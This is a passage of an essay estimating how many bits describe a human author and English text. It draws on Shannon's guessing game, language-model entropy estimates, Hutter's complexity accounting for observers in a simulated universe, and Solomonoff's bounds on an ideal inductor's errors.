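Merkle considers this figure accurate only to within a factor of ten, and it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. It also depends on how one converts test scores into bits. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) recount in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* that Landauer did this for pictures by imagining that memory stores each one under a random code. Landauer replied to a detailed critique of his estimate.

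Mollica and Piantadosi estimated only how much information an English speaker has to learn about the language itself. Their best guess is 12.5 million bits, within a range of 0.8 to 41 million. Word meanings account for 12 million of these bits. To get that number, they treated each meaning as a small region in a 300-dimensional space, estimated that placing a word takes about 1 bit per dimension, and multiplied the resulting 300 bits per word by 40,000 words and idioms. The sounds of those words take another 400,000 bits, and their rough frequencies 80,000.

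Syntax takes only about 700 bits. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated this from 111 textbook sentences that linguists had chosen to cover the main constructions of English. For each sentence, they counted the possible ways of grouping its words into phrases and took the base-2 logarithm, which gives the bits needed to pick out the right grouping. A three-word sentence has two groupings and needs 1 bit, while an eleven-word sentence has 16,796 and needs about 14.

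Nearly all of the 12.5 million bits come from multiplying three rough numbers. The lower bound for meaning instead assumes that children are born with 40,000 concepts and only have to match them to 40,000 words, which takes log₂(40,000!), or about 554,000 bits. The researchers also left out several kinds of knowledge they could not measure, including which words are likely to follow which. That knowledge helps a reader guess the next word, so 12.5 million bits are probably not enough to predict text well.

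### From a lifetime of action to a shelf of novels

The 10 bits per second in Zheng and Meister's paper is also a limit on what people do. A fast typist produces two words, or about ten characters, a second, which is 10 bits per second at 1 bit per character. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded needs about 5.5 seconds to take in one of 2^65 possible arrangements, which is about 12 bits per second. Other tasks in their survey range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects. The typing figure is calculated from an assumed 1 bit per character, so it is not independent evidence that English is predictable.

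A person who acts continuously at 10 bits per second, 16 hours a day for 60 years, can express at most about 12.6 billion bits. This limit does not measure how much the person stores.

| What the estimate counts | Bits | Kind of estimate | Bearing on the writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths of all synapses | 5 × 10^14 | Loose upper bound on stored strengths | Remote, since most of this detail never affects a sentence |
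| 100 sleepless years of learning | 3 × 10^10 | Generous upper bound | Everything the author could draw on from experience |
| 60 years of action | 1.3 × 10^10 | Approximate ceiling on output | Includes every choice the author makes, written or not |
| Genome | 6 × 10^9 | Upper bound on inheritance | Indirect, and nearly the same for every author |
| Long-term memory | about 10^9 | Central estimate, good to a factor of ten | The facts and experiences the author can write about |
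| Knowledge of a language | 1.25 × 10^7 | Best guess, from 0.8 to 41 million | Direct, but mostly shared with other speakers |

Even the lowest estimate for language alone, 0.8 million bits, is five times the length of Hutter's ten-page program for physics, and the memory estimate is about 6,000 times that length. But none of these estimates is a lower bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of an author. Someone who had memorised a million decimal digits of π would store 3.3 million bits by a count like Landauer's, although a very short program prints the same digits. An author's memories could likewise have a shorter description that derives them from something else.

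Very little of an author's memory can appear in a body of work. A novel of 100,000 words has about 600,000 characters, including spaces, so twenty such novels have 12 million. With an alphabet of 27 symbols, encoding each character separately takes at most 5 bits per character, or 60 million bits for all twenty novels. Their shortest description therefore cannot include a billion-bit memory. At 1 bit per character, the novels come to 12 million bits, about a thousandth of what their author could express in 60 years.

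### Shannon's guessing game

The figure of 1 bit per character goes back to an experiment that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He used an alphabet of 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. If all of them were equally likely and independent, each would take log 27, or 4.75 bits. In English they are neither, because E is common and H often follows T. Shannon wanted to measure the combined effect of all such regularities, including those no one could list, so he used people who already knew them.

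Shannon showed a subject a passage up to some point and had them guess the next character until they got it right, recording how many guesses each character took. According to Debowski (2018), the text was *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. The counts contain the same information as the text, because a perfect copy of the subject could turn them back into letters by making the same guesses in the same order. But most of the counts are ones, so they are much easier to compress than the letters.

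Let q₁ be the fraction of characters that took one attempt, q₂ the fraction that took two, and so on. For an ideal guesser, the entropy per character lies between two limits:

Σ i · (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) · log i ≤ H ≤ Σ qᵢ · log(1/qᵢ)

There are two limits because subjects with different levels of confidence can produce the same counts. Suppose that 80 per cent of characters take one attempt, 10 per cent take two and 10 per cent take three. The subject may have had, for every character, a favourite with an 80 per cent chance of being right and two alternatives with a 10 per cent chance each, in which case the entropy is 0.92 bits. Or the subject may have been certain of 70 per cent of the characters and found three candidates equally likely for each of the rest, in which case the entropy is only 0.3 × log₂ 3, or 0.48 bits.

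Shannon put the entropy of English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, according to Teahan and Cleary (1996), *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* narrows this range by using a computer model to simulate Shannon's guessing game. It assumes that the true entropy lies less than 0.6 of the way from the lower limit to the upper one, which makes it at most about 1 bit per character. The simulated model represented letters but not words, so the assumption is a plausible guess for real English.

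The lower limit of 0.6 bits may also be too high, because the formula is valid only for someone who always guesses in the best possible order, and Shannon's human subjects probably did not. A better guesser would need fewer attempts and could lower both limits.

### Placing bets on the next letter

Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced the guesses with bets, which do reveal confidence. Their subjects divided their whole capital among the 27 symbols before each character appeared. The stake on the correct symbol paid 27 for 1, and the other stakes were lost. If a subject starts with one unit of money and has S after n characters, the estimate of the entropy per character is

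log 27 − (1/n) · log S

The rate at which a good predictor's capital grows measures the regularity of the text. A subject who spreads the money evenly always ends up with one unit, and the estimate stays at 4.75 bits. A subject who always puts half of the money on the correct symbol multiplies the capital by 13.5 each time. Since log₂ 13.5 is about 3.75, the estimate is then 4.75 − 3.75 = 1 bit.

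Cover and King used the same book as Shannon and arrived at 1.25 bits per character, according to Teahan and Cleary. Kontoyiannis gives their result as 1.25 to 1.35. This is close to the top of Shannon's range, as one would expect from human gamblers. People tend to bet too much on long shots, as they do in lotteries, and every badly placed bet raises the estimate.

### Why a predictor can only give an upper bound

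Gamblers, guessers and language models all share this limitation. If the true source is P and a predictor uses the probabilities Q, the average number of bits needed to encode the source's output with the predictor's help is

H(P) + Σ P · log(P/Q)

The second term is the extra loss from the predictor's mistakes, and it is never negative. The toy writer from earlier, who outputs the bit listed in its table with probability 0.9, has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A predictor that has the table but gives the listed bit a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.52 bits. One that gives it 0.99 has an average loss of 0.68 bits, because its loss is so large on the rare occasions when the writer outputs the other bit. A predictor without the table has an average loss of 1 bit.

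The predictor's score combines the unpredictability of the source with the predictor's own mistakes, and the score alone is not enough to separate them. An ordinary predictor would need as many bits per digit for π as for random digits, although the entropy rate of π's digits is zero. English could likewise contain an undiscovered regularity that would let a better predictor use fewer bits than any known one.

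The bound also applies only to text that the predictor has not already seen. A language model that has memorised *Hamlet* can encode the play in very few bits, but only because the play is stored in the model. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) therefore includes dated BBC news articles among its texts, to test models on writing published after their training data.

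### What language models measure

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Encoding the token that follows takes log(1/probability) bits, so the model in effect does what the gamblers in Cover and King's experiment did, but without tiring. Scheibner and colleagues ran four models on web pages, Wikipedia articles, news, stories and poems. With 100 characters of preceding web text, the code lengths were within Shannon's limits. With more context, they kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of approaching a floor, whereas Shannon had thought that the entropy levelled off at around 100 characters.

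Wolfgang Hilberg argued in 1990 that Shannon's data fitted a steady decline instead, in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of preceding characters. If this continued forever, the entropy rate of English would be zero. At that pace, 1 bit per character after 100 characters would fall to 0.1 bits after 10,000, but Scheibner and colleagues found a much slower decline. Their results leave open whether it eventually stops. Even if the entropy rate were zero, the total number of bits needed to describe the writing could keep growing while the number per character shrank.

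Predictability varies widely around the average. As the context grows, a rising share of tokens becomes almost perfectly predictable, while others remain hard to predict. A new character's surname takes many bits to encode when it first appears and very few on later pages. Poems took significantly more bits per character than web pages or Wikipedia, and their rate seemed to reach a real lower limit. Poets may be harder to predict, but Scheibner and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen less poetry in training.

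*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a language-model estimate of 2.56 nats (3.7 bits) per token. The paper assumes three to four characters per token, which gives 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character and agrees with Shannon's estimate. With the roughly 4.5 characters per token that Scheibner and colleagues measured for their models, the estimate would be about 0.8 bits per character.

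*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) uses a different method and estimates 0.77 bits per character for books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older works, and 0.74 for long prose by the language model GPT-5. The method uses the 27-symbol alphabet and estimates probabilities from strings that recur in the text, leaving out rare ones. It does not produce a code that could transmit the text, so its estimates are not guaranteed to be upper bounds. The gap of 0.03 bits is too small to show that human authors are less predictable than GPT-5.

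All of these estimates lie between about 0.7 and 1.3 bits per character, roughly a quarter or less of the 4.75 bits that random letters would need. The four models that Scheibner and colleagues used have only 1 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger models generally predict text better, so those available today would probably give a lower bound.

These code lengths leave out the bits needed to describe the model. The smaller of the two commercial models with published sizes, Llama 3.2 1B, has 1.23 billion parameters, which take up about 20 billion bits at 16 bits each. Including them all would make a two-part code for twenty novels absurdly long. Scheibner and colleagues point out that a general-purpose compressor has to learn the language from the text it compresses, whereas a language model has learned it in advance. They consider the second case closer to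 what people usually mean by the entropy of English. The code length in that case is the number of bits needed to encode a text for a reader who already knows the language, so the bits needed to describe that knowledge have to be counted separately.

### How a complicated author writes predictable text

Much of the predictability comes from rules the author did not choose. Spelling determines most of the letters in a long word once the first few are known, and grammar limits which kinds of word can come next. The rules of syntax take very few bits to state, if Mollica and Piantadosi are right, but they constrain every sentence.

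The subject of a text narrows the choices further. A reader halfway through a book about Jefferson expects Virginia, Congress and the names of his friends. Code lengths may fall partly because a longer sample reveals a text's fixed theme and style more precisely. Scheibner and colleagues suspect that passages thousands of characters apart also depend on each other directly, as when the end of a story resolves something from its beginning. Since the code lengths have not levelled off, theme and style could explain the whole fall only if the words were extremely predictable once the theme was known, at less than half a bit per character.

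Readers' limited memories may also shape language. *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing* uses predictive information, the number of bits of information that a sequence's past gives about its future. Sequences with more of it take more parameters and more data to learn, so learners who struggle with long-range dependencies will favour languages with little of it. This helps explain why people can learn a language from limited experience. It does not explain the low entropy rate of language, because a series of fair coin tosses has no predictive information but has an entropy rate of 1 bit per toss.

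The last reason is that writing conveys little information per second. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about 10^9 bits per second and that a person's actions express about 10. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10 bits per second count only differences that change the outcome of a task. Typed text, for example, depends on which keys the typist presses, but not on most of what else they physically do, such as how hard they press or whether they blink between keystrokes.

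Suppose an instrument also recorded the time of each keystroke to the nearest millisecond, and the timing varied unpredictably with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. By the Gaussian formula used for the sensor, the timing would add about 6.4 bits per keystroke, several times as many as the letter itself requires. A detailed physical record of someone writing would therefore compress much worse than the text. Text compresses well partly because an alphabet leaves out small physical variations, much as a thermometer averages over the motion of molecules.

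The predictability of the writing also depends on how much of the author's state the source includes. If an author has already planned a chapter in detail, the chapter is more predictable to someone who knows the plan. Including the plan in the source lengthens the source's program and lowers the entropy of the chapter, so bits move from the part of the two-part code that encodes the chapter to the part that encodes the program.

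### One author and a million authors

A corpus, meaning a large collection of texts usually by many people, differs from a single author far more in complexity than in entropy rate. If a source picks one of eight billion authors at random and prints a novel by that person, a reader who knew every author perfectly would need at most 33 extra bits to identify the author, because log₂(8 billion) is about 33. Spread over the novel's 600,000 characters, this is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. But the program for such a source has to describe all eight billion authors.

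It can do so for much less than the sum of their separate descriptions. A program can state what the authors share once, and then list only how each of them departs from it:

K(all authors) ≤ K(what they share) + Σ K(each author, given what they share) + a small overhead

Describing what a million English-speaking authors know of the language takes 12.5 trillion bits if each author's knowledge is described separately and comes to 12.5 million bits. If 99 per cent of that knowledge is common to all of them, a joint description takes about 125 billion bits, a hundredth as much. The 99 per cent is only an illustration, but with a million authors, even a small unshared part for each adds up to more than everything they share. Shared knowledge of history, science and popular culture saves bits in the same way.

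A corpus also contains many facts that do not follow from one another. A birth date within a known century takes about 15 bits to specify, and knowing one person's date hardly helps predict a stranger's. The birth dates in a million biographies of different people therefore take about 15 million bits, more than Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess for an entire language. A second biography of the same person adds almost nothing to this total, because the date can be copied from the first. The complexity of a corpus depends on how many different facts it contains, so a corpus can grow enormously by repetition without becoming much more complex.

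The web corpus that Scheibner and colleagues used draws on more than 365 million documents. If each contributed just 1,000 bits found nowhere else, about a longish paragraph at 1 bit per character, the corpus would hold 365 billion independent bits, ten times Zheng and Meister's ceiling on everything one person could inherit and learn in a century without sleep. Most of those documents contain very little information about the people who wrote them. At that rate, a page of 3,000 characters can convey at most about 3,000 bits about its author, whose memory holds perhaps a billion bits.

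## Is the author already contained in the program for physics?

An author holds thousands of times more information than Hutter's ten-page program for physics, according to the estimate for long-term memory. An obvious objection to this comparison is that authors are made of atoms, which obey the laws of physics, so a program that simulates the universe also simulates every author in it and every page they wrote. It therefore seems wrong to count the authors a second time.

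To make the argument precise, suppose that physics is computable, and let q be a program that contains the laws and the initial state and outputs the whole history of the universe. Somewhere in that history is a printed copy of a certain novel, in the form of ink molecules on paper. A second program, s, takes the history as its input, finds the copy and converts the ink into characters. Running q and then s prints the novel, so

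K(novel) ≤ length(q) + length(s) + constant

The program s is a readout that picks one observer's data out of a simulated universe. A short program exists for every book ever printed if the readout is short and q determines every word of the novel, but both conditions need checking.

### A universe that contains every book

The mere fact that a program's output contains a text is worth very little. Hutter shows this with a universe made by writing the whole numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101, …), which gives 11011100101… Every finite binary string appears somewhere in this sequence. It therefore contains every novel, and also a complete digital film of our universe, if the universe is finite and has a digital description. The program that prints the sequence is only a few lines long, much shorter than any physical theory.

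An observer in this universe cannot predict the next bit from the record so far, because that record appears in the sequence infinitely often, followed by a 0 as often as by a 1. Observers who knew their position could read off the future, but the position takes as many bits to state as the record itself. For example, the record 1011 is the binary form of eleven, and it is the eleventh number in the list. A record may also appear earlier, across the boundary between two numbers, but there are too few short addresses for most records to have one. A novel of 600,000 characters takes 3 million bits at 5 bits per character, and its address would typically be about as long.

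Hutter therefore includes the observer's address in the length of a theory. What he calls a complete theory of everything specifies five things: the initial conditions, the rule by which the state evolves, the location of the observer, the random noise, and the observer's powers of perception. If two such theories both reproduce the observations, one should choose the theory with the shorter total length. He begins with a simplified version that leaves out noise and perception:

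length(initial conditions) + length(evolution) + length(location)

By this measure, the list of all numbers goes from the shortest theory to the longest. The measure also counts against a more serious proposal, Schmidhuber's universe that runs every possible program. To make predictions in it, observers have to specify which program generates their own surroundings. That takes as many bits as an ordinary physical theory, so the complete theory is slightly longer than the ordinary one.

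The observer's viewpoint can matter even in ordinary astronomy. A model with the Sun at the centre needs an extra calculation to work out where the planets appear in the sky from a moving Earth. If this model and an Earth-centred one both fitted the old astronomical tables perfectly, Hutter would prefer the Sun-centred model only if it saved more bits elsewhere than the extra calculation takes. The Sun-centred model is also more accurate, so the Earth-centred model needs more bits to correct its errors.

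### What does an address cost?

To locate a person in our universe, Hutter imagines numbering the stars in the order they formed. He estimates that about 10^22 stars exist now and triples that number to include stars that have died. Picking out the Sun then takes log(3 × 10^22), or about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person from 7 billion takes 33. The full address is 111 bits long, about the storage needed for a fourteen-letter word.

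An address made of coordinates would be longer, but still short. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres, so specifying one cubic metre takes 268 bits, and specifying one second since the Big Bang takes another 59. The length of the address grows only with the logarithm of the size of the universe. If the volume were a trillion times greater, the address would need just 40 more bits. Hutter uses this to defend theories that put us at an apparently random place in an enormous universe, because the extra bits are few compared with what such theories gain in predictive power.

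However, numbering the stars requires a program that can recognise a star. The output of q consists of unlabelled particles or field values, and the 111 bits do not include definitions of a star, a planet or a person. A readout for a novel also has to distinguish ink from paper and follow the lines in order.

There are few estimates of how many bits this recognition takes. One comes from the programmer Hal Finney (2008), in *Re: MGA 1*, a message to a mailing list about theories of the multiverse. He was applying Wei Dai's UDASSA framework, in which the probability of having a certain experience depends on the lengths of the programs that output a description of it. Finney described a program that simulates a universe with simple laws, looks at one location and records the neural events there in some standard form. He estimated its length at tens of thousands of bits, compared with billions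 of bits for the raw neural data.

In *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney therefore expected most of the probability of observers like us to come from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects the observer. A rock could not substitute for the brain, because a program that extracted somebody's thoughts from the rock's moving atoms would already have to contain those thoughts. Likewise, if a readout could find the novel in any heap of sand, the text would come from the readout and not from the simulated universe.

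Finney also pointed out that a lasting recording is easier to locate than a brief event, because the program can specify the time less precisely. If a book stays on a shelf for a century, a readout can use any of about three billion seconds, which saves around 32 bits compared with an event that lasts one second. If a million copies exist, the shortest address among them is likely to be about 20 bits shorter still. The readout can therefore take the text from a library copy instead of from the author writing it.

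Christiano has argued that even a simple readout adds a lot to the program. In the discussion thread *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critic considered a small Turing machine with 80 output instructions, each of which writes a 0, writes a 1 or does nothing. Choosing one of the 3^80 sets of instructions takes only about 127 bits. Christiano replied that none of these sets would make the machine print what a camera inside its simulated world had recorded. His example was a universe that runs on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, where a dataset might be the magnetisation of part of a hard drive moving quickly across the grid. To read it, the machine would need many states beyond those that run the grid, though Christiano did not estimate how many.

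A commenter on Christiano's post *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* objected that all these lengths depend on the choice of description language, and that this freedom lets the theory fit almost any laws. The objection is particularly strong for addresses, because 111 bits is shorter than almost any translator between two languages. One can reasonably conclude only that a readout probably takes far fewer bits than the billion in an author's memory. Even if Finney's guess were a thousand times too low, the readout would still be under a billion bits.

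### How can a part be more complex than the whole?

With a short address, an author would be only slightly more complex than the universe. Yudkowsky reached a very different conclusion in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008). He imagined a program that simulates all of space and time and every quantum branch, meaning every history in which quantum events turned out differently. This program is short because it needs only the laws of physics. A program that prints just the Earth needs both the laws and directions to the Earth, so the Earth is more complex than the universe that contains it.

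The Mandelbrot set is a familiar example of the same effect. A very simple equation generates all of this fractal's endless detail, but a program that prints one particular swirl also needs the swirl's location. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity*, a later explanation of the idea, compares the Earth with a multiverse on the condition that the multiverse developed deterministically from the laws of physics.

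Yudkowsky estimated that finding the Earth among all the quantum branches would take about as much information as listing the positions of all its atoms. The Earth has about 10^50 atoms, so even at one bit per atom his address is about 10^48 times longer than Hutter's. Hutter's address only specifies a place within a single history that the program has already produced, while Yudkowsky's must also specify which history, precisely enough to fix the position of every atom on the planet.

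Yudkowsky's essay includes a thought experiment about evolution that helps explain why selecting a history can take so many bits. A program creates artificial organisms, makes 10^44 of them compete over many generations, and prints the one with the highest score. The winner may be extremely intricate, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the length of the program, because the program already determines which organism wins. The winner's address is also short, since "the highest scorer" is enough to identify it. But if somebody makes a few million random changes to the simulation, the complexity of the whole system rises sharply, because an exact description now has to list the changes. He therefore claims only that a closed system without a source of true randomness cannot become more complex.

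The complexity of a real author depends on which version of the experiment more closely resembles the history of life. If nothing random ever happened, the program for physics already determines human evolution, the English language and the author's childhood. If random events affected any of these, a description of the novel has to account for those events.

### The cost of choosing a history

In quantum theory, as physicists usually understand it, random events happen constantly. Hutter leaves them out when he calculates the 111-bit address, but in his full formula they add the residual term log(1/P). For a novel, P is the probability that a universe with these laws, examined by this readout, yields exactly this text. The decay of an atom in a distant galaxy adds no bits if the text would be the same either way. An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening adds about 10 bits if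 the text depended on it.

Quantum events are tiny, but chaos can make their effects large. Molecules in a gas have a Lyapunov exponent of 10^11 per second, so a difference of one part in 10^20 in a molecule's position would grow 10^20-fold in about half a nanosecond. Nobody has measured how much such differences affect human affairs, but it would be surprising if they never did.

Suppose, for illustration, that chance decides which of 100 million sperm fertilises an egg. Specifying the result takes about 27 bits per conception. An author has 2,046 ancestors going back ten generations, or roughly three centuries, if nobody appears in the family tree twice. Specifying all of their conceptions and the author's own takes about 55,000 bits, a third of the length of Hutter's ten-page program. This leaves out the eggs, the marriages, the wars, the history of the English language and the accidents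 of the author's own life. Using a pointer to the author moves all this information from the description of the author to the description of the history that produced the author, without removing any of it.

Finney's program has the same problem, because his list of parts includes no bits for specifying the outcomes of random events. If chance determined even a thousandth of the billions of bits of neural data, the program would need millions of bits to reproduce the data exactly, far more than he estimated.

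However, the length of the text limits how many bits are needed to select a history. At 5 bits per character, there are at most 2^3,000,000 possible texts as long as the novel. All the texts with a probability below 2^−3,000,100 have a combined probability of less than 2^−100, so it is safe to assume that the readout did not produce one of them. (If somebody chose the address only after seeing where the novel was, the limit rises by about the length of the readout.) Billions of years of quantum events may lie behind the novel, but selecting a history that contains it takes at most about 3 million bits plus the length of the readout. By the same reasoning, selecting a history that contains the whole Earth takes at most as many bits as an exact list of its atoms, which agrees with Yudkowsky's estimate.

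This argument also works for the shortest programs, because their weights 2^−length add up to at most one. Except in extremely unlikely cases, no description of the novel can be shorter than log(1/P) by much more than the length of the readout. The description through physics is longer than log(1/P) only by the length of the laws, the initial state and the readout. A direct description would instead use knowledge of English, the world and the author's habits. If quantum theory gives the right probabilities and the initial state is short, even the best direct description can be only slightly shorter than the one through physics. The description through physics can't be much shorter than the best direct one either, because both have to include the accidents that shaped the text.

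For a very short text, a description through physics may not involve the author. A poem of 60 characters takes at most 300 bits to write out, and that many bits could specify only about eleven of the conceptions in the illustration. If the readout converts whatever is at an address into letters, the most probable way for a universe to yield the poem at a given address may be a chance arrangement of dust. Selecting that arrangement amounts to spelling out the poem. As with the toy writer's table, including the author's history shortens the description only if there is enough writing for the history to save more bits than it takes to specify.

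### What if nothing is random?

If Schmidhuber is right that a small program generates all apparent quantum randomness, selecting a history takes no extra bits. Suppose the initial state is also short, the laws take Hutter's 160,000 bits, and the readout takes tens of thousands, like Finney's. A description of twenty novels through physics would then take about 200,000 bits. Even for a reader who already knows English, encoding the novels at 1 bit per character takes 12 million bits, about sixty times as many.

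*Hazards for formal specifications*, a post by Christiano (2011), considers what this would mean for attempts to define a person mathematically, for example as the simplest program that reproduces the person's behaviour. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of the person consists mostly of that description. Anyone who found it would have learned the laws of physics, but the program would contain no separate account of the person's memories or character. With unlimited computing time, they could run the program to see what the person does.

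Determinism shortens the description only if the initial state is also short. Otherwise chaos gradually exposes hidden digits of the initial state, as it does in the rule 4x(1−x), and the description has to include those digits instead of the quantum outcomes. Nobody has found a short generator for quantum events or a short description of the initial state. The most cautious assumption is therefore that the accidents of evolution, culture and biography add to the length of the description somewhere.

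### A camera needs an address too

Hutter uses a video camera as his example of an observer to avoid having to model a human being. The camera may be fixed to the Earth or mounted on a robot. Its readout has to specify the camera's position, its direction and what it can detect, so a camera stream needs the same five ingredients as a novel.

| Ingredient | For a novel | For a camera stream | Length |
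|---|---|---|---|
| Initial conditions | Shared | Shared | Unknown |
| Evolution | Shared | Shared | About 160,000 bits for Hutter's ten pages |
| Location | One copy of the book | The camera, at each moment | From 111 bits to a few hundred, given a way to recognise the target |
| Perception | From ink to characters | From light to stored numbers | No agreed figure; tens of thousands of bits for Finney's brain readout, including the laws and location |
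| Noise | Accidents behind the author and the text | Accidents behind the scene, plus photon and sensor noise | At most about 3 million bits for one novel, but growing with every frame for a camera |

It is therefore misleading to compare ten pages of physics with a billion-bit author. The ten pages generate a universe without selecting anybody's observations from it, whereas the author is one particular thing inside that universe. A fairer comparison is between the author's text and the record of a particular instrument. For a learner with unlimited computing time, both are readouts of the same universe, and a description of the two together needs the laws and the initial state only once:

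K(novel and stream) ≤ length(q) + length(both readouts) + log(1/P) + constant

Here q contains only the laws and the initial state, and P is the probability of getting the novel and the stream together. The novel and the stream may also share some of the accidents. A camera on a London street records shop signs in English, and the history that explains the signs also explains much of the novel. For a telescope pointed at a dark patch of sky, human history explains only why the telescope exists and where it points. Most of its record is photon noise. A one-megapixel image like Pence and colleagues' example contains 6 million bits of noise, enough to encode ten novels at 1 bit per character, and none of those bits helps to predict a novel.

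The complexity of the author as a source depends on how much of this history the source includes. One could define the source as whatever text the readout produces from a certain address, and leave all of history to chance. Its program would contain only the laws, the initial state and the readout, perhaps 200,000 bits if the initial state is short. An ideal inductor would give this source vastly more prior weight than one whose program includes a billion-bit author. But the simple source gives any particular novel a tiny probability, because human evolution, the English language and the author's life must all first arise by chance. A source that includes the author gives the novel a much higher probability from the first page.

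The difference shrinks as the inductor reads. Each page rules out histories that would have produced a different text, and after enough pages most of the remaining probability belongs to histories that contain this author or someone who writes the same way. The simple source then predicts the next page about as well as the source that included the author from the start. Its predictions of the early pages were poor because there was not yet enough text to narrow down the author.

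Hutter includes both physical and written data in an observer's record, which covers the results of scientific experiments, lessons at school and books the observer has read. If a robot turned the pages of a novel in front of its camera, the text would be part of the camera stream. A program that already had the readout for that stream would need no separate address for the book, only instructions for finding the pages in the images and turning them into letters.

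## How much does an ideal inductor have to learn from each source?

An ideal inductor starts without knowing which source produces its data, so its early predictions are worse than those of someone who knows the source. The gap closes as the data arrive. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the gap, added up over all predictions, has an upper bound proportional to the length of the source's program.

### From prior weight to a limit on errors

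The universal prior's probability for some data x is a sum over all computable sources. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for the true source, μ:

ξ(x) ≥ 2^−K(μ) · μ(x)

Taking logarithms turns the probabilities into code lengths:

log(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log(1/μ(x)) + K(μ)

The ideal inductor therefore needs at most K(μ) more bits than somebody who knows the source. This limit holds for every string and does not grow with the length of the data.

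Suppose now that the data are binary. At some step the true source gives a 1 the probability p, and the inductor gives it q. The average number of bits lost at that step is at least 2(p − q)²/ln 2, by a standard result called Pinsker's inequality. For example, if p is 0.9 and q is 0.5, the loss is 0.53 bits and the inequality guarantees 0.46. The losses at all steps add up to at most K(μ) bits, so

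expected total of (p − q)² ≤ (ln 2)/2 · K(μ), or about 0.35 K(μ)

Rathmanner and Hutter give a limit twice as large, because they add up the squared errors for both symbols, 0 and 1.

With the earlier illustrative figures of 160,000 bits for the laws of physics and a billion bits for an author, the limits on total squared error are about 55,000 and 350 million. An inductor that assigns a probability of 0.5 when the right probability is 0.9 makes a squared error of 0.16. It could do this about 350,000 times before reaching the limit for the laws of physics, and about 2.2 billion times for the author.

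Since the total error is finite, the errors must eventually shrink toward zero, but the limit doesn't restrict when they happen. A source might print a million ones and then switch to something else, and K(μ) would then include the bits that specify the switch. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that after n ones in a row, the inductor gives a zero a probability of roughly 2^−K(n). Because a program that switches at a round number is shorter, a zero is more probable after exactly 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, though both probabilities are tiny.

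### Why the true cost may be much lower

These are upper limits, and an ideal inductor can lose very few bits in learning a source with a long program. For example, a coin's probability of landing heads might be a number with a million random binary digits. Its program has to contain those digits, so K(μ) is about a million bits. But a very short program can estimate the probability from the tosses so far. Over a million tosses, it loses only about ten bits compared with someone who knows every digit, because the later digits don't matter in a record of that length. Rathmanner and Hutter prove that the ideal inductor's loss exceeds that of any computable predictor of this kind by at most about the length of the predictor's program.

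The toy writer, whose table holds about a million arbitrary bits, is a similar case. Encoding 1,000 bits of its output takes about 470 bits on average with the table, and 1,000 bits with a short program that treats every bit as a coin toss. The ideal inductor therefore loses at most about 530 bits plus the length of that program, whereas the bound based on the writer's complexity is over a million bits.

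For a human author, the general limit on total squared error is too loose to be useful on any realistic body of work. Twenty novels take 60 million bits at 5 bits per character. Giving every bit a probability of one half would produce a squared error of at most 0.25 per bit, or 15 million in total, far below the limit of 350 million. The limit for the author starts to rule out possible results only after about 1.4 billion bits, which is over 450 novels. The limit for the laws starts to rule them out after about 220,000 bits.

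The limit falls to about 69,000 if the source is the 200,000-bit simulated universe that leaves human history to chance, but that source itself predicts the first pages badly.

The bound on the ideal inductor's errors is tighter for deterministic sources. A deterministic source μ gives the actual data a probability of one, so the inductor can encode all of the data in at most K(μ) bits. Each time the inductor gives the correct next bit a probability below one half, it uses more than one bit of that code length, so it makes fewer than K(μ) wrong guesses. If the source endlessly repeats a random string of a million bits, the inductor should guess about half a million bits wrong on the first pass and very few afterwards.

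Rathmanner and Hutter make the same point with a sequence of identical images, each with a complexity of about a million bits. After the first image, a short program that copies it can predict all the others. They therefore give a second limit, which covers only the errors still to come after n observations. It is proportional to

K(μ | data so far) + K(n)

plus a constant. The expression K(a | b) means the length of the shortest program that outputs a when it receives b as input. What the inductor still has to learn is thus the part of the source that a program cannot reconstruct from the data already seen.

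### When the complex source becomes cheaper to record

To describe a source's output, an inductor needs the model bits once and the residual bits for every symbol. Suppose a simple, noisy source has 10,000 model bits and 4 residual bits per symbol, while a complex, predictable source has a billion model bits and 1 residual bit per symbol. Describing n symbols takes 10,000 + 4n bits for the first source and 1,000,000,000 + n bits for the second.

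| Symbols recorded | Simple, noisy source | Complex, predictable source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 million bits | 1.001 billion bits |
| 333 million | 1.33 billion bits | 1.33 billion bits |
| 10 billion | 40 billion bits | 11 billion bits |

The complex source has a shorter total description than the simple one once the record exceeds about 330 million symbols, the length of some 550 novels. Ranking the sources by total length therefore gives the same order as ranking them by model length only for records shorter than this.

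The reversal can come much earlier, because a description of the text does not have to include the whole author. Suppose a model of English alone takes Mollica and Piantadosi's 12.5 million bits and leaves 2 residual bits per character (an illustrative figure). Text then takes fewer total bits to record than the noisy source after about 6.2 million characters, or ten novels.

Two records can also be matched by time instead of by number of symbols. If an instrument takes a thousand readings in the time an author writes one character, the instrument's record becomes the longer one after about 250,000 characters, less than half a novel. All of these totals include noise as well as structure, so none of them shows how much there is to learn from either record.

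### Measuring only what helps prediction

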